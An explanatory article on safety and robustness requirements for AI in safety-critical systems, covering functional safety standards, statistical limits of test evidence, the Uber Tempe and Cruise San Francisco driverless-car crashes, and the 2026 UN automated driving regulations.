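# Safety and robustness requirements for AI in critical settings, and the evidence that AI improves safety and cyber defence

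## What safety and robustness mean for an AI system

Safety and robustness are two properties that engineers and regulators ask of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before they let it do work in which an error can injure people or stop an essential service. Such systems already steer taxis, halt factory machines when somebody walks too close, watch the networks of water plants for intruders and search software for flaws that an attacker could use. Most are machine-learning models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from adjusting a large set of numbers (the weights) until the output fits a collection of examples (the training data). No programmer writes the rules that the finished model follows, which is much of the reason such models are difficult to trust.

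ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A machine can therefore be safe even if it occasionally hurts someone, as long as the people who set the limit on tolerable risk accept how often and how badly this happens. That limit changes as technology improves.

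Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when inputs or conditions differ from those it was built and tested for, whether by accident or through an attack. Cybersecurity is the protection of a system against people who try to change its behaviour, steal from it or shut it down. The two overlap, and the EU's AI Act, which has a binding article on the subject, separates them slightly differently. Under the Act, robustness concerns errors, faults, inconsistencies and unexpected situations, while deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity.

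One fault can be a failure of robustness, safety and security at once. Suppose a camera watches a robot arm, and a model is meant to stop the arm whenever a person is in the picture. The training photographs mostly showed people standing in dark overalls, so when a worker kneels in a pale coat, the model fails to detect them. That is a failure of robustness, and it becomes a failure of safety because the arm keeps moving towards the worker. If someone discovers that a pale coat has this effect and wears one to cause trouble, the same weakness is also a security hole. More varied training photographs might help with all three, and so might a light beam that stops the arm when someone crosses it, regardless of the model's output.

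Policymakers grouped the same properties together early on. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group the Commission appointed, set out seven requirements, including "technical robustness and safety". This requirement covers resilience and security, a fall-back plan for when something goes wrong, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility, all to minimise and prevent unintentional harm. The guidelines had no legal force, as the AI Act's *Recital 27* confirms. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, adds in *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* that a system should remain robust under foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, throughout its lifetime. Neither document specifies how reliable a system must be or what a developer would have to show, questions that safety engineers had been answering for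 other kinds of machine for decades.

### How engineers show that a machine is safe

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a protective function, called a safety function, working correctly when needed. One example is stopping a machine when a person comes near. The general standard is IEC 61508, first published in 1998 and now in its 2010 edition, and many industries have their own version. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains the procedure.

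The process begins with a hazard analysis, in which engineers ask what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. Lundteigen's example is a washing machine. The rotating drum is a hazard, or potential source of harm. The hazardous event is somebody opening the door while the drum turns, and the consequences range from a wet floor to crushed fingers. If the risk is higher than the people responsible will accept, the machine needs a safety function, perhaps a lock that holds the door until the drum stops. The engineers write a specification of what the lock must do and how reliably. They then design it, check each stage of the design against the specification, and test the finished installation as a whole. For as long as the machine is in use, they record failures and recalculate the failure rate.

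The reliability target is a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 that limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The bands below apply to functions that work continuously or face at least one demand a year.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent to one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
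| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

Some industries regard SIL 4 as unrealistic and leave it out. Railway signalling relies on it.

The grade also determines how carefully the developers must work. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of other valves, but software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and it fails every time the same circumstances recur. Standards bodies call this a systematic failure, which can be removed only by changing the design or a similar root cause. Component failure rates don't cover such failures well, so the standard addresses them through development methods. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, for instance, it highly recommends computer-aided checking of the error-prone parts of a programming language. Car makers follow a related standard, ISO 26262, whose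 grades run from A to D and depend on how severe a hazardous event would be, how often drivers are exposed to it and whether they could control it.

Developers can gather the results into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In a good safety case, a reader can trace any hazard to the requirement that addresses it, the part of the design that meets that requirement, and the test that checked the design.

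### Why a trained model fits this badly

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI in safety functions, according to Lundteigen, and work on a standard that would allow it is still under way. The obstacle arises early, at the written specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, ask what the specification is for recognising a pedestrian. Engineers can write "identify pedestrians" as a requirement and trace it to a hazard, but they cannot write out every condition under which part of an image shows a pedestrian, the way they can write out when a door lock should release. Developers use a training set in place of the missing rules, and a training set is always incomplete. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) argues that if engineers cannot fully specify perception, they cannot fully verify it.

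Salay and colleagues did not rule out learned models in cars. People seem to grasp categories like "pedestrian" partly through examples, so learning may be the only practical way to build such a function. They proposed relaxing the demand for a complete specification and writing partial ones. For example, a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, so the software can discard any detection taller than that. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) adds a specification of the data set to the strongest partial specification available. Both ideas help, but the height rule shows their limits. It removes false alarms but does nothing when the model misses a real pedestrian, which is the error that kills people.

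Missed cases are especially likely under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, gives the example of a skateboard that detection software ignores because it moves faster than the walkers in the training data. The software works as trained, but its training did not cover the situation. Unanticipated behaviour by a person on foot also played a part when a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. More data narrows the gap, but dangerous situations are rarer than ordinary ones, so datasets tend to contain few of them. ISO/IEC also warn that further training on the conditions a system meets most often can make a model worse at handling rare but real ones.

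An adversary can look for the gaps on purpose. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed with simple arithmetic how tiny alterations can add up. Take the plainest kind of model, which multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. Let it have 10,000 inputs, the pixels of a small picture, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Every weight has size 0.01; some are positive and some negative. The attacker shifts each pixel by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each pixel then adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the output, and 10,000 of them add

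10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

In general, the output changes by the size of the shift times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. No pixel has changed by more than two or three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, but if the model's decision depends on whether the sum is above or below some threshold, a change of 1 may easily flip the decision.

If each pixel instead goes up or down by 0.01 at random, with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel. The output then typically moves by the square root of 10,000, multiplied by 0.0001, which is 0.01. That is a hundred times less than an attacker achieves with changes of the same size. So a model can pass any number of tests on randomly noisy images and still fail on images that an attacker has altered deliberately. Goodfellow and colleagues found this in networks that read handwritten digits. Their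 attack caused errors on 89.4% of altered images. Adding random noise during training barely helped, with error rates of 86% to 90%. Training on adversarial examples reduced the rate to 17.9%, but the network was still highly confident when it was wrong.

The linear sum probably does not fully explain adversarial attacks on modern networks, which have many layers and do more than add up their inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks behave between an image and its adversarial version and found significant non-linearity, more of it in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This weakens the linear explanation for deep networks, but the explanation still holds for simple models, which are also vulnerable to the attacks.

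Copies of a model also fail together. Brake discs wear out at different times, but all cars running the same weights will make the same error on the same input. Duplicating a component is the standard protection against random breakdowns, but it does not protect against these errors when the duplicates are identical. Salay and colleagues suggested running different models with different training sets side by side and treating disagreement as a warning. This seems sensible for accidental errors, but it is weaker against an attacker because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, models with different designs and training data often misclassify the same adversarial example.

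Updates also complicate testing. When a programmer corrects one line of conventional code, a reviewer can often work out what else the change affects. This is harder to do for a retrained model, because retraining can produce different weights even from the same data, and a slightly different training set may completely change the model's internal structure. Strictly speaking, earlier test results apply only to the old model. A developer who finds a dangerous fault still has to fix it, and must then decide how much of the old evidence to discard.

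In the 1980s, Lundteigen recounts, many engineers doubted that programmable controllers belonged in safety systems at all, because software was less transparent than wired relays, its faults could stay hidden for years, and it was too easy to change. The profession eventually worked out methods that made programmable safety systems acceptable, and it may do the same for AI. But the comparison is limited, because those controllers ran logic that people had written and others could read.

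### What a clean test record can prove

When engineers cannot check a model against a full specification, they can instead run it for a long time and count the failures. They can work out how long they need to run it with fairly simple probability.

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at the usual 95% level, set this chance equal to 5%:

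(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The rule of three, which the paper *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate when no failures have been observed. With no failures in 300 trials, the bound is about 1 in 100. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, 300 trials without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the system is safe.

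For a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, setting 3/*n* equal to one in a million gives *n* = 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A year has 8,760 hours, so a single machine would need about 342 years. If one dangerous failure occurs in that time, the requirement rises to roughly 4.7 million hours by the same reasoning. Each higher level multiplies the required hours by ten, so the upper limit of SIL 4 would take one machine about 34,000 years.

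Kalra and Paddock applied the calculation to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a widely cited report for the research institute RAND. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the driverless death rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate, would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years.

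In December 2025 the software engineer Derek Jones challenged Kalra and Paddock's 400-year estimate on a mailing list for safety engineers, asking why it assumed only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Jones had changed the question. Kalra and Paddock asked how anyone could know that a car is safe enough before allowing it onto the roads in large numbers, and 100,000 cars would be driving only after someone had made that decision. Strigini compared this to aviation, where most large airliners have had low accident rates but regulators must still judge, at certification, whether a new type will be one of the rare exceptions. The reply seems right about approval, but Jones's arithmetic also matters, because it means that systems already in wide use can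 produce evidence that no test programme could.

The calculation also makes the evidence look stronger than it is in some respects. It assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same and that what happens in one hour is independent of what happens in the next. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a fatal failure during testing would force a redesign, which could make the data obsolete. The assessment also depends on how detailed the record is. For example, a log may show that the monitor that decides when a car should brake has failed, but not whether it braked unnecessarily or failed to brake when it should have. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such coarse data can lead to dangerously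 optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

In another respect the calculation is too harsh, since it assumes that assessors know nothing about the car except its mileage. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles are needed if assessors start with some justified confidence, for example because a simple, conventionally checked subsystem can always stop the car. Their method makes the least favourable assumptions consistent with that confidence. If the assessors are 90% sure before the road test that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If they are only 10% sure, they need 476 million. Whether a clean record is sufficient therefore depends on the strength of the argument made before the test, so testing can add to a safety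 case but is a poor substitute for one.

### Proving a system safe, and making something safer with it

ISO/IEC distinguish between AI that forms part of a safety function, AI that runs equipment guarded by conventional safety functions, and AI that helps people design safety functions. The burden of proof differs for each. The distinction rests on two questions that discussions of AI and safety often treat as one: what must be proved about an AI system before people rely on it, and whether using it makes something else safer, such as a road, a factory or a computer network.

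The answers need different evidence and can conflict. A camera system that misses one person in five could never be the only safeguard between a worker and a press. But it might prevent many injuries as an extra warning in a yard that had no monitoring before, which can be checked by comparing accidents with and without it. Conversely, Salay and colleagues warn that drivers may grow complacent when they overestimate what an assistance system can do, so that people are harmed although no component has malfunctioned. For a program that searches code for security flaws, a limit on dangerous failures per hour hardly makes sense. More useful measures would be how many real flaws it finds, how much time its false reports waste, and whether anyone repairs the flaws before an attacker exploits them.

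## Two driverless-car accidents: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, which was about 79% owned by General Motors (GM), ran over a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just hit, then dragged her along the street. Both cars had an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that does all the driving while switched on. The cars' data show what the software inferred from moment to moment, so investigators can examine whether a requirement could have exposed each fault beforehand.

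### The last six seconds in Tempe

The fullest account of the Tempe crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is a US federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them.

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was driving itself at about 44 mph along a dry, lit road just before ten at night, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Night driving at this speed was within the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it was supposed to work. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from left to right, at a place with no crossing. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350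 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
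| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its kind. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. The software also discarded the earlier positions whenever the classification changed. The pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time, but after most changes the software predicted that she was standing still, because one position gives no speed or direction. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she was moving along the lane like a car or a cyclist.

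Uber could expect an experimental system to misclassify objects. The worse mistake was arguably in the ordinary program logic, which discarded good information about the pedestrian's position because the system was uncertain how to classify her. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. About 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer past her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

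By 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator got no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car would sound an alarm and slow gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

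Uber also limited the software's braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, although the car could manage about 9 on that road, and let the deceleration rise by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching that limit would therefore have taken 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds remained before the collision. Even without the delay, the car would not have stopped in time, though the pedestrian would have had slightly longer to get clear.

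The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movement. The factory system avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to walk past, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the benefit. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it much more slowly.

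That left the operator to respond, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

### Uber's organisation and its regulators

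The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed three contributing factors at Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

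Putting the operator first among the causes is debatable, given the NTSB's own evidence. Its report describes people as very poor at monitoring automation and more likely to miss a failure when failures are rare. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Uber relied mainly on her to intervene in an emergency but gave her no warning when one began.

Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people, but it had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. In autumn 2017 Uber cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the footage unless somebody had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators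 to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, but its software made no allowance for anyone intending to cross there. A competent safety department would probably have noticed this mismatch.

Test driving did not reveal the weakness in time. Uber's cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times. Uber had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents while its system was driving, and none involved hitting a pedestrian. By the rule of three, 50,000 trips without such a collision show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 17,000 trips. This bound applies to the software and its operators together, since an operator could step in when the software failed.

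No regulator was checking either. Arizona required no application or safety plan for a test car with an operator inside. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, had published guidance and invited developers to submit safety self-assessments, but did not require or evaluate them. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. Disabling the Volvo's emergency braking did not violate federal standards, because none required a car to have it.

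The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments compulsory and judge whether they include adequate safeguards, such as monitoring of the operator. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate the application before issuing a permit. It asked the association of state vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system, which is a set of audited procedures that an organisation uses to find, reduce and monitor risks over a product's life.

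By then, Uber had resumed testing with two operators in each car. It left the Volvo's emergency braking on and used a camera that raised an alarm when the driver looked away. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

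### San Francisco: a second movement after the crash

Cruise's taxis had nobody at the wheel, so the software also had to decide what to do after a collision. Cruise (2024) released two reviews it had commissioned. The consultancy Exponent did an engineering analysis, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what the company told regulators.

On the evening of 2 October 2023 a woman entered a crosswalk against the signal, walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one. A human driver in a Nissan hit her there at about 22 mph without braking, and later fled. The Cruise software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan and checking whether either would enter the car's path, but it did not account for what might happen if they collided. Over the next 2.9 seconds the Cruise car sped up from 17.6 to 19.1 mph, while the Nissan carried the woman forward and threw her into the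 Cruise car's lane. She landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her, the last moment when a braking command could have prevented contact. The command came about half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, since people typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and the car needed more than another second to stop. This seems right about avoiding her, but a driver who saw someone struck in the next lane might at least have slowed down. Exponent did not calculate how much braking earlier would have reduced the force of the impact.

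The software's next decision is harder to excuse. Its response to a collision depended partly on which side of the car was hit, which it inferred from the object's last tracked position. The lidar sensors that supplied this position were no longer detecting most of the woman's body, only a raised leg bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side impact, although she was in front of the car. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane.

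The car was already in that lane, but Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. After standing still for less than a tenth of a second, the car moved off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was rotating differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

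Pulling over is a protective measure, meant to get a car out of traffic after something has gone wrong. Here it added to the harm because the software had located the woman incorrectly. Exponent noted that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

### What Cruise told the regulators

A Cruise engineer posted internally about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning, and more than 100 employees knew about it before the company briefed officials that day. Quinn Emanuel found that the people giving the briefings relied on a 45-second video and waited for questions. Connection problems disrupted the video in the meetings with NHTSA and with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In the NHTSA meeting, an engineer also paused it at the moment of impact and never restarted it. Nobody told either agency in words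 that the car had moved with the woman underneath.

NHTSA received the full video that afternoon. Its rules required "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise's written reports to the agency after one day and after ten days both left out the dragging. Cruise had given a paralegal primary responsibility for these reports, with little supervision by its lawyers. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly over this omission, as Cruise acknowledged. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive then resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff.

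Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to mislead anyone. It pointed out that hiding the video from one agency while sending it to another would have made little sense. This conclusion calls for caution because the firm interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also notes that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and California's Public Utilities Commission $112,500. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

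### Which requirements would have caught the faults

A regulator could have looked for these faults with a scenario test, which puts the car in a specified situation and checks its response, or with a process audit, which examines how a company finds and controls risks. A regulator could also require companies to report crashes and warning signs.

| Fault | Requirement most likely to catch it |
|---|---|
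| Uber: lost positions, no allowance for crossing away from a crosswalk | Scenario test with a dummy pushing a bicycle across a road at night |
| Uber: delayed and limited braking | Scenario test that also measures impact speed |
| Uber: factory braking disabled without a full replacement | Process audit |
| Uber: one poorly supervised operator | Process audit, or a duty to report phone violations |
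| Cruise: no allowance for a collision in the next lane | Scenario test with a collision between other road users |
| Cruise: frontal impact registered as a side impact | Scenario test with a dummy in many positions around and under the car |
| Cruise: wrongly labelled lane edge | Process audit of how the company checks its maps |
| Cruise: dragging left out of briefings and reports | Reporting duty, with penalties |

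Tests for the Tempe accident would have been easy to devise, since Uber already used dummies to train its operators. A test for the San Francisco accident would have been harder, because few designers would have thought of a woman thrown from another car with one leg raised. A broader test, requiring the car to remain stopped whenever a person might be underneath, could have worked without anyone predicting the exact circumstances. But somebody would still have had to consider what pulling over might do to a person under the car. A hazard analysis should address that question, and an audit can check whether a company has done the analysis properly.

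Cruise already had a duty to report crashes, but its first reports were incomplete. The duty gave the authorities grounds to penalise the company for the omission, which may make other companies more careful. Reporting can also distort behaviour. California makes developers report how often the driving system disengages, and the NTSB mentions a criticism that this could tempt them to keep a system driving when it should hand over control. No single requirement covers every row of the table, and the United Nations regulations of 2026 on automated driving combine all three kinds of requirement.

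### The cost of delay

Requirements like these take time to meet, and human drivers continue to kill people in the meantime. The NTSB testified to the US Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, about 100 a day, and linked the large majority of these deaths to human error. If driverless cars could prevent a modest share of them, a year's delay might result in thousands of deaths, and no accident report would list the delay as a cause.

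This is a serious argument, but it assumes that the system is safer than human drivers, or soon will be. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles by October 2023. At the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.05 deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would be very weak evidence that the cars were safer. Waymo, a rival robotaxi company, has since built a much longer record. The share of deaths linked to human error does not show that automated systems are safer either, because they make errors of their own, including some that an alert person would not.

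The argument also does not establish how much delay the missing safeguards would have caused. Keeping a second operator and checking the camera footage would have cost Uber some money and put fewer cars on the road. Without these safeguards, Uber had a fatal crash, stopped testing on public roads for nine months, and resumed at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. The tests endangered people who had not agreed to take part, while getting safe driverless cars sooner would have benefited mostly other people. Saving lives quickly also did not require Uber to turn off the Volvo's automatic braking, which came standard on the car.

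## The 2026 UN regulations on automated driving

Before 2026, no worldwide rules set out what a company had to show before it put a fully driverless car on the road. On 24 June 2026, governments adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the United Nations body in Geneva where they agree on technical requirements for vehicles. The two contain essentially the same requirements, which apply to automated driving systems and not to systems that only assist a driver. They address many of the faults behind the Tempe and San Francisco accidents, but leave much to the judgement of whoever examines the car.

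### Two texts with different legal force

The requirements exist in two versions because countries belong to two treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, a government authority examines a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and other countries that apply the same regulation accept the approval. The United States, Canada and China never joined that treaty but belong to the 1998 Agreement, which produces common technical texts but does not oblige countries to accept each other's approvals. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports the results of the two votes.

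| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Vote on 24 June | Unanimous; more than half of the 62 parties took part | 13 countries in favour, including the US, Canada and China |
| Who checks the car | An approval authority, before sale | Depends on national law |
| Mutual recognition | Yes | No |
| When it applies | Expected from about 30 January 2027 | Once a country puts it into national law |

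On 30 July the United Nations (2026) formally notified the parties to the 1958 Agreement of Regulation No. 185, giving them six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them object, or at least 13 of the 62. Otherwise it enters into force as soon as the six months end, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month, which is wrong for No. 185.

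The GTR has existed since the June vote but does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 Agreement should start a national process to incorporate all or part of the GTR. A party that concludes it cannot do so must write to WP.29 with the reason.

### What a manufacturer has to show

An authority examines the manufacturer as well as the car. The manufacturer must run a safety management system that covers development, production and use on the road. The system must include periodic internal and external audits, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley. Uber's self-driving division would probably have failed such an audit in 2018.

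The manufacturer also describes the operational design domain, including its geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and the other road users the car will meet. This domain determines how much evidence the manufacturer must provide. A shuttle that runs at 30 km/h on one dry campus needs far less than a taxi that works all over a city in winter.

Within that domain, the car must meet general requirements. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers, quoted several from the draft GTR in comments to NHTSA. The system must obey traffic rules, and its driving "shall not cause collisions". If a collision is unavoidable, the system must try to reduce its severity. Uber's software would have failed the last requirement, because it braked hard only when braking hard could still prevent a collision.

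The draft requires the car to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move. Cruise's software registered a collision, although it got the side wrong, so this rule would have kept the car from moving off with a woman underneath. The Alliance objected that emergency workers in parts of the United States may take a long time to arrive. A long wait is a real drawback, since a stationary car can block a road or cause another crash, but it seems reasonable to accept this to avoid driving over somebody.

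To show that the car meets these requirements, the manufacturer combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Simulation can cover a huge number of dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. On a track, engineers can test the real brakes and sensors using a dummy, and public roads expose the car to situations that nobody thought to simulate.

Simulated results are only reliable if the simulator is accurate, so the simulator has to be tested too. One way is to run the same manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator, then compare where the car detects an object, when it brakes and where it stops. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that follows UN vehicle rules, summarises a late amendment that requires manufacturers to document what each simulation tool covers and identify its limitations. For example, Volvo's reconstruction of the Tempe crash assumed perfect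 sensors. A manufacturer that used such a simulation would have to state that assumption, and would need other evidence about what its sensors miss.

All this material goes into the safety case, which an independent reviewer checks before the authority assesses it. The draft did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The authority can also run its own tests to confirm the results, but the draft GTR left this to each country.

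Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety problems and report serious ones. The draft's reporting thresholds include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. The Alliance complained that the injury threshold could cover somebody who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and the damage threshold a car with a broken sensor after a minor bump. These complaints have some merit, because too many trivial reports can hide the important ones. But a threshold that is too high is worse, since a fleet may have many unreported small incidents before its first serious injury.

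Near misses could provide an even earlier warning. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a European Commission paper that tested possible indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883. This means the indicator would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

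Each car also needs a data recorder. The late amendment requires it to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In Tempe, that would have covered the whole period from the first radar detection, 5.6 seconds before impact. In San Francisco, it would probably have included the dragging, which Cruise left out of its first reports. A recording makes such an omission much easier to prove, though it does not ensure that a company will hand the recording over promptly.

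### Careful drivers and average drivers

The regulations require an automated driving system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". They set no numerical threshold for either requirement. Unreasonable risk is close to what ISO/IEC call risk that is not tolerable, and it includes dangers that no single human driver poses, such as a software fault that affects every car in a fleet at once.

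Driving as well as a careful person is harder than beating the average. Crash statistics include people who drive drunk, half asleep or far above the speed limit, and these people cause more than their share of crashes. Suppose they drive 10% of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as everybody else. If a careful driver's crash rate is 1, the average is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9.

A system with a rate of 1.5 would then crash 21% less often than average but still 50% more often than a careful driver. Showing that a system meets the stricter standard also takes more evidence. If the same ratio held for fatal crashes, the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated would become about 520 million. Comparisons with average human crash rates, including many of those for Waymo, therefore do not show whether a system meets the UN standard.

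An average can also hide a particular weakness. A car might have few crashes overall because it never speeds or gets tired, yet regularly fail to detect people on crutches, whom a competent and careful driver would notice.

It is difficult to decide what this imaginary driver would do. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they decide this, taking national differences into account. They could model a reference driver, list the behaviour expected of a careful person, or combine the two, with no presumption that one approach is better than another.

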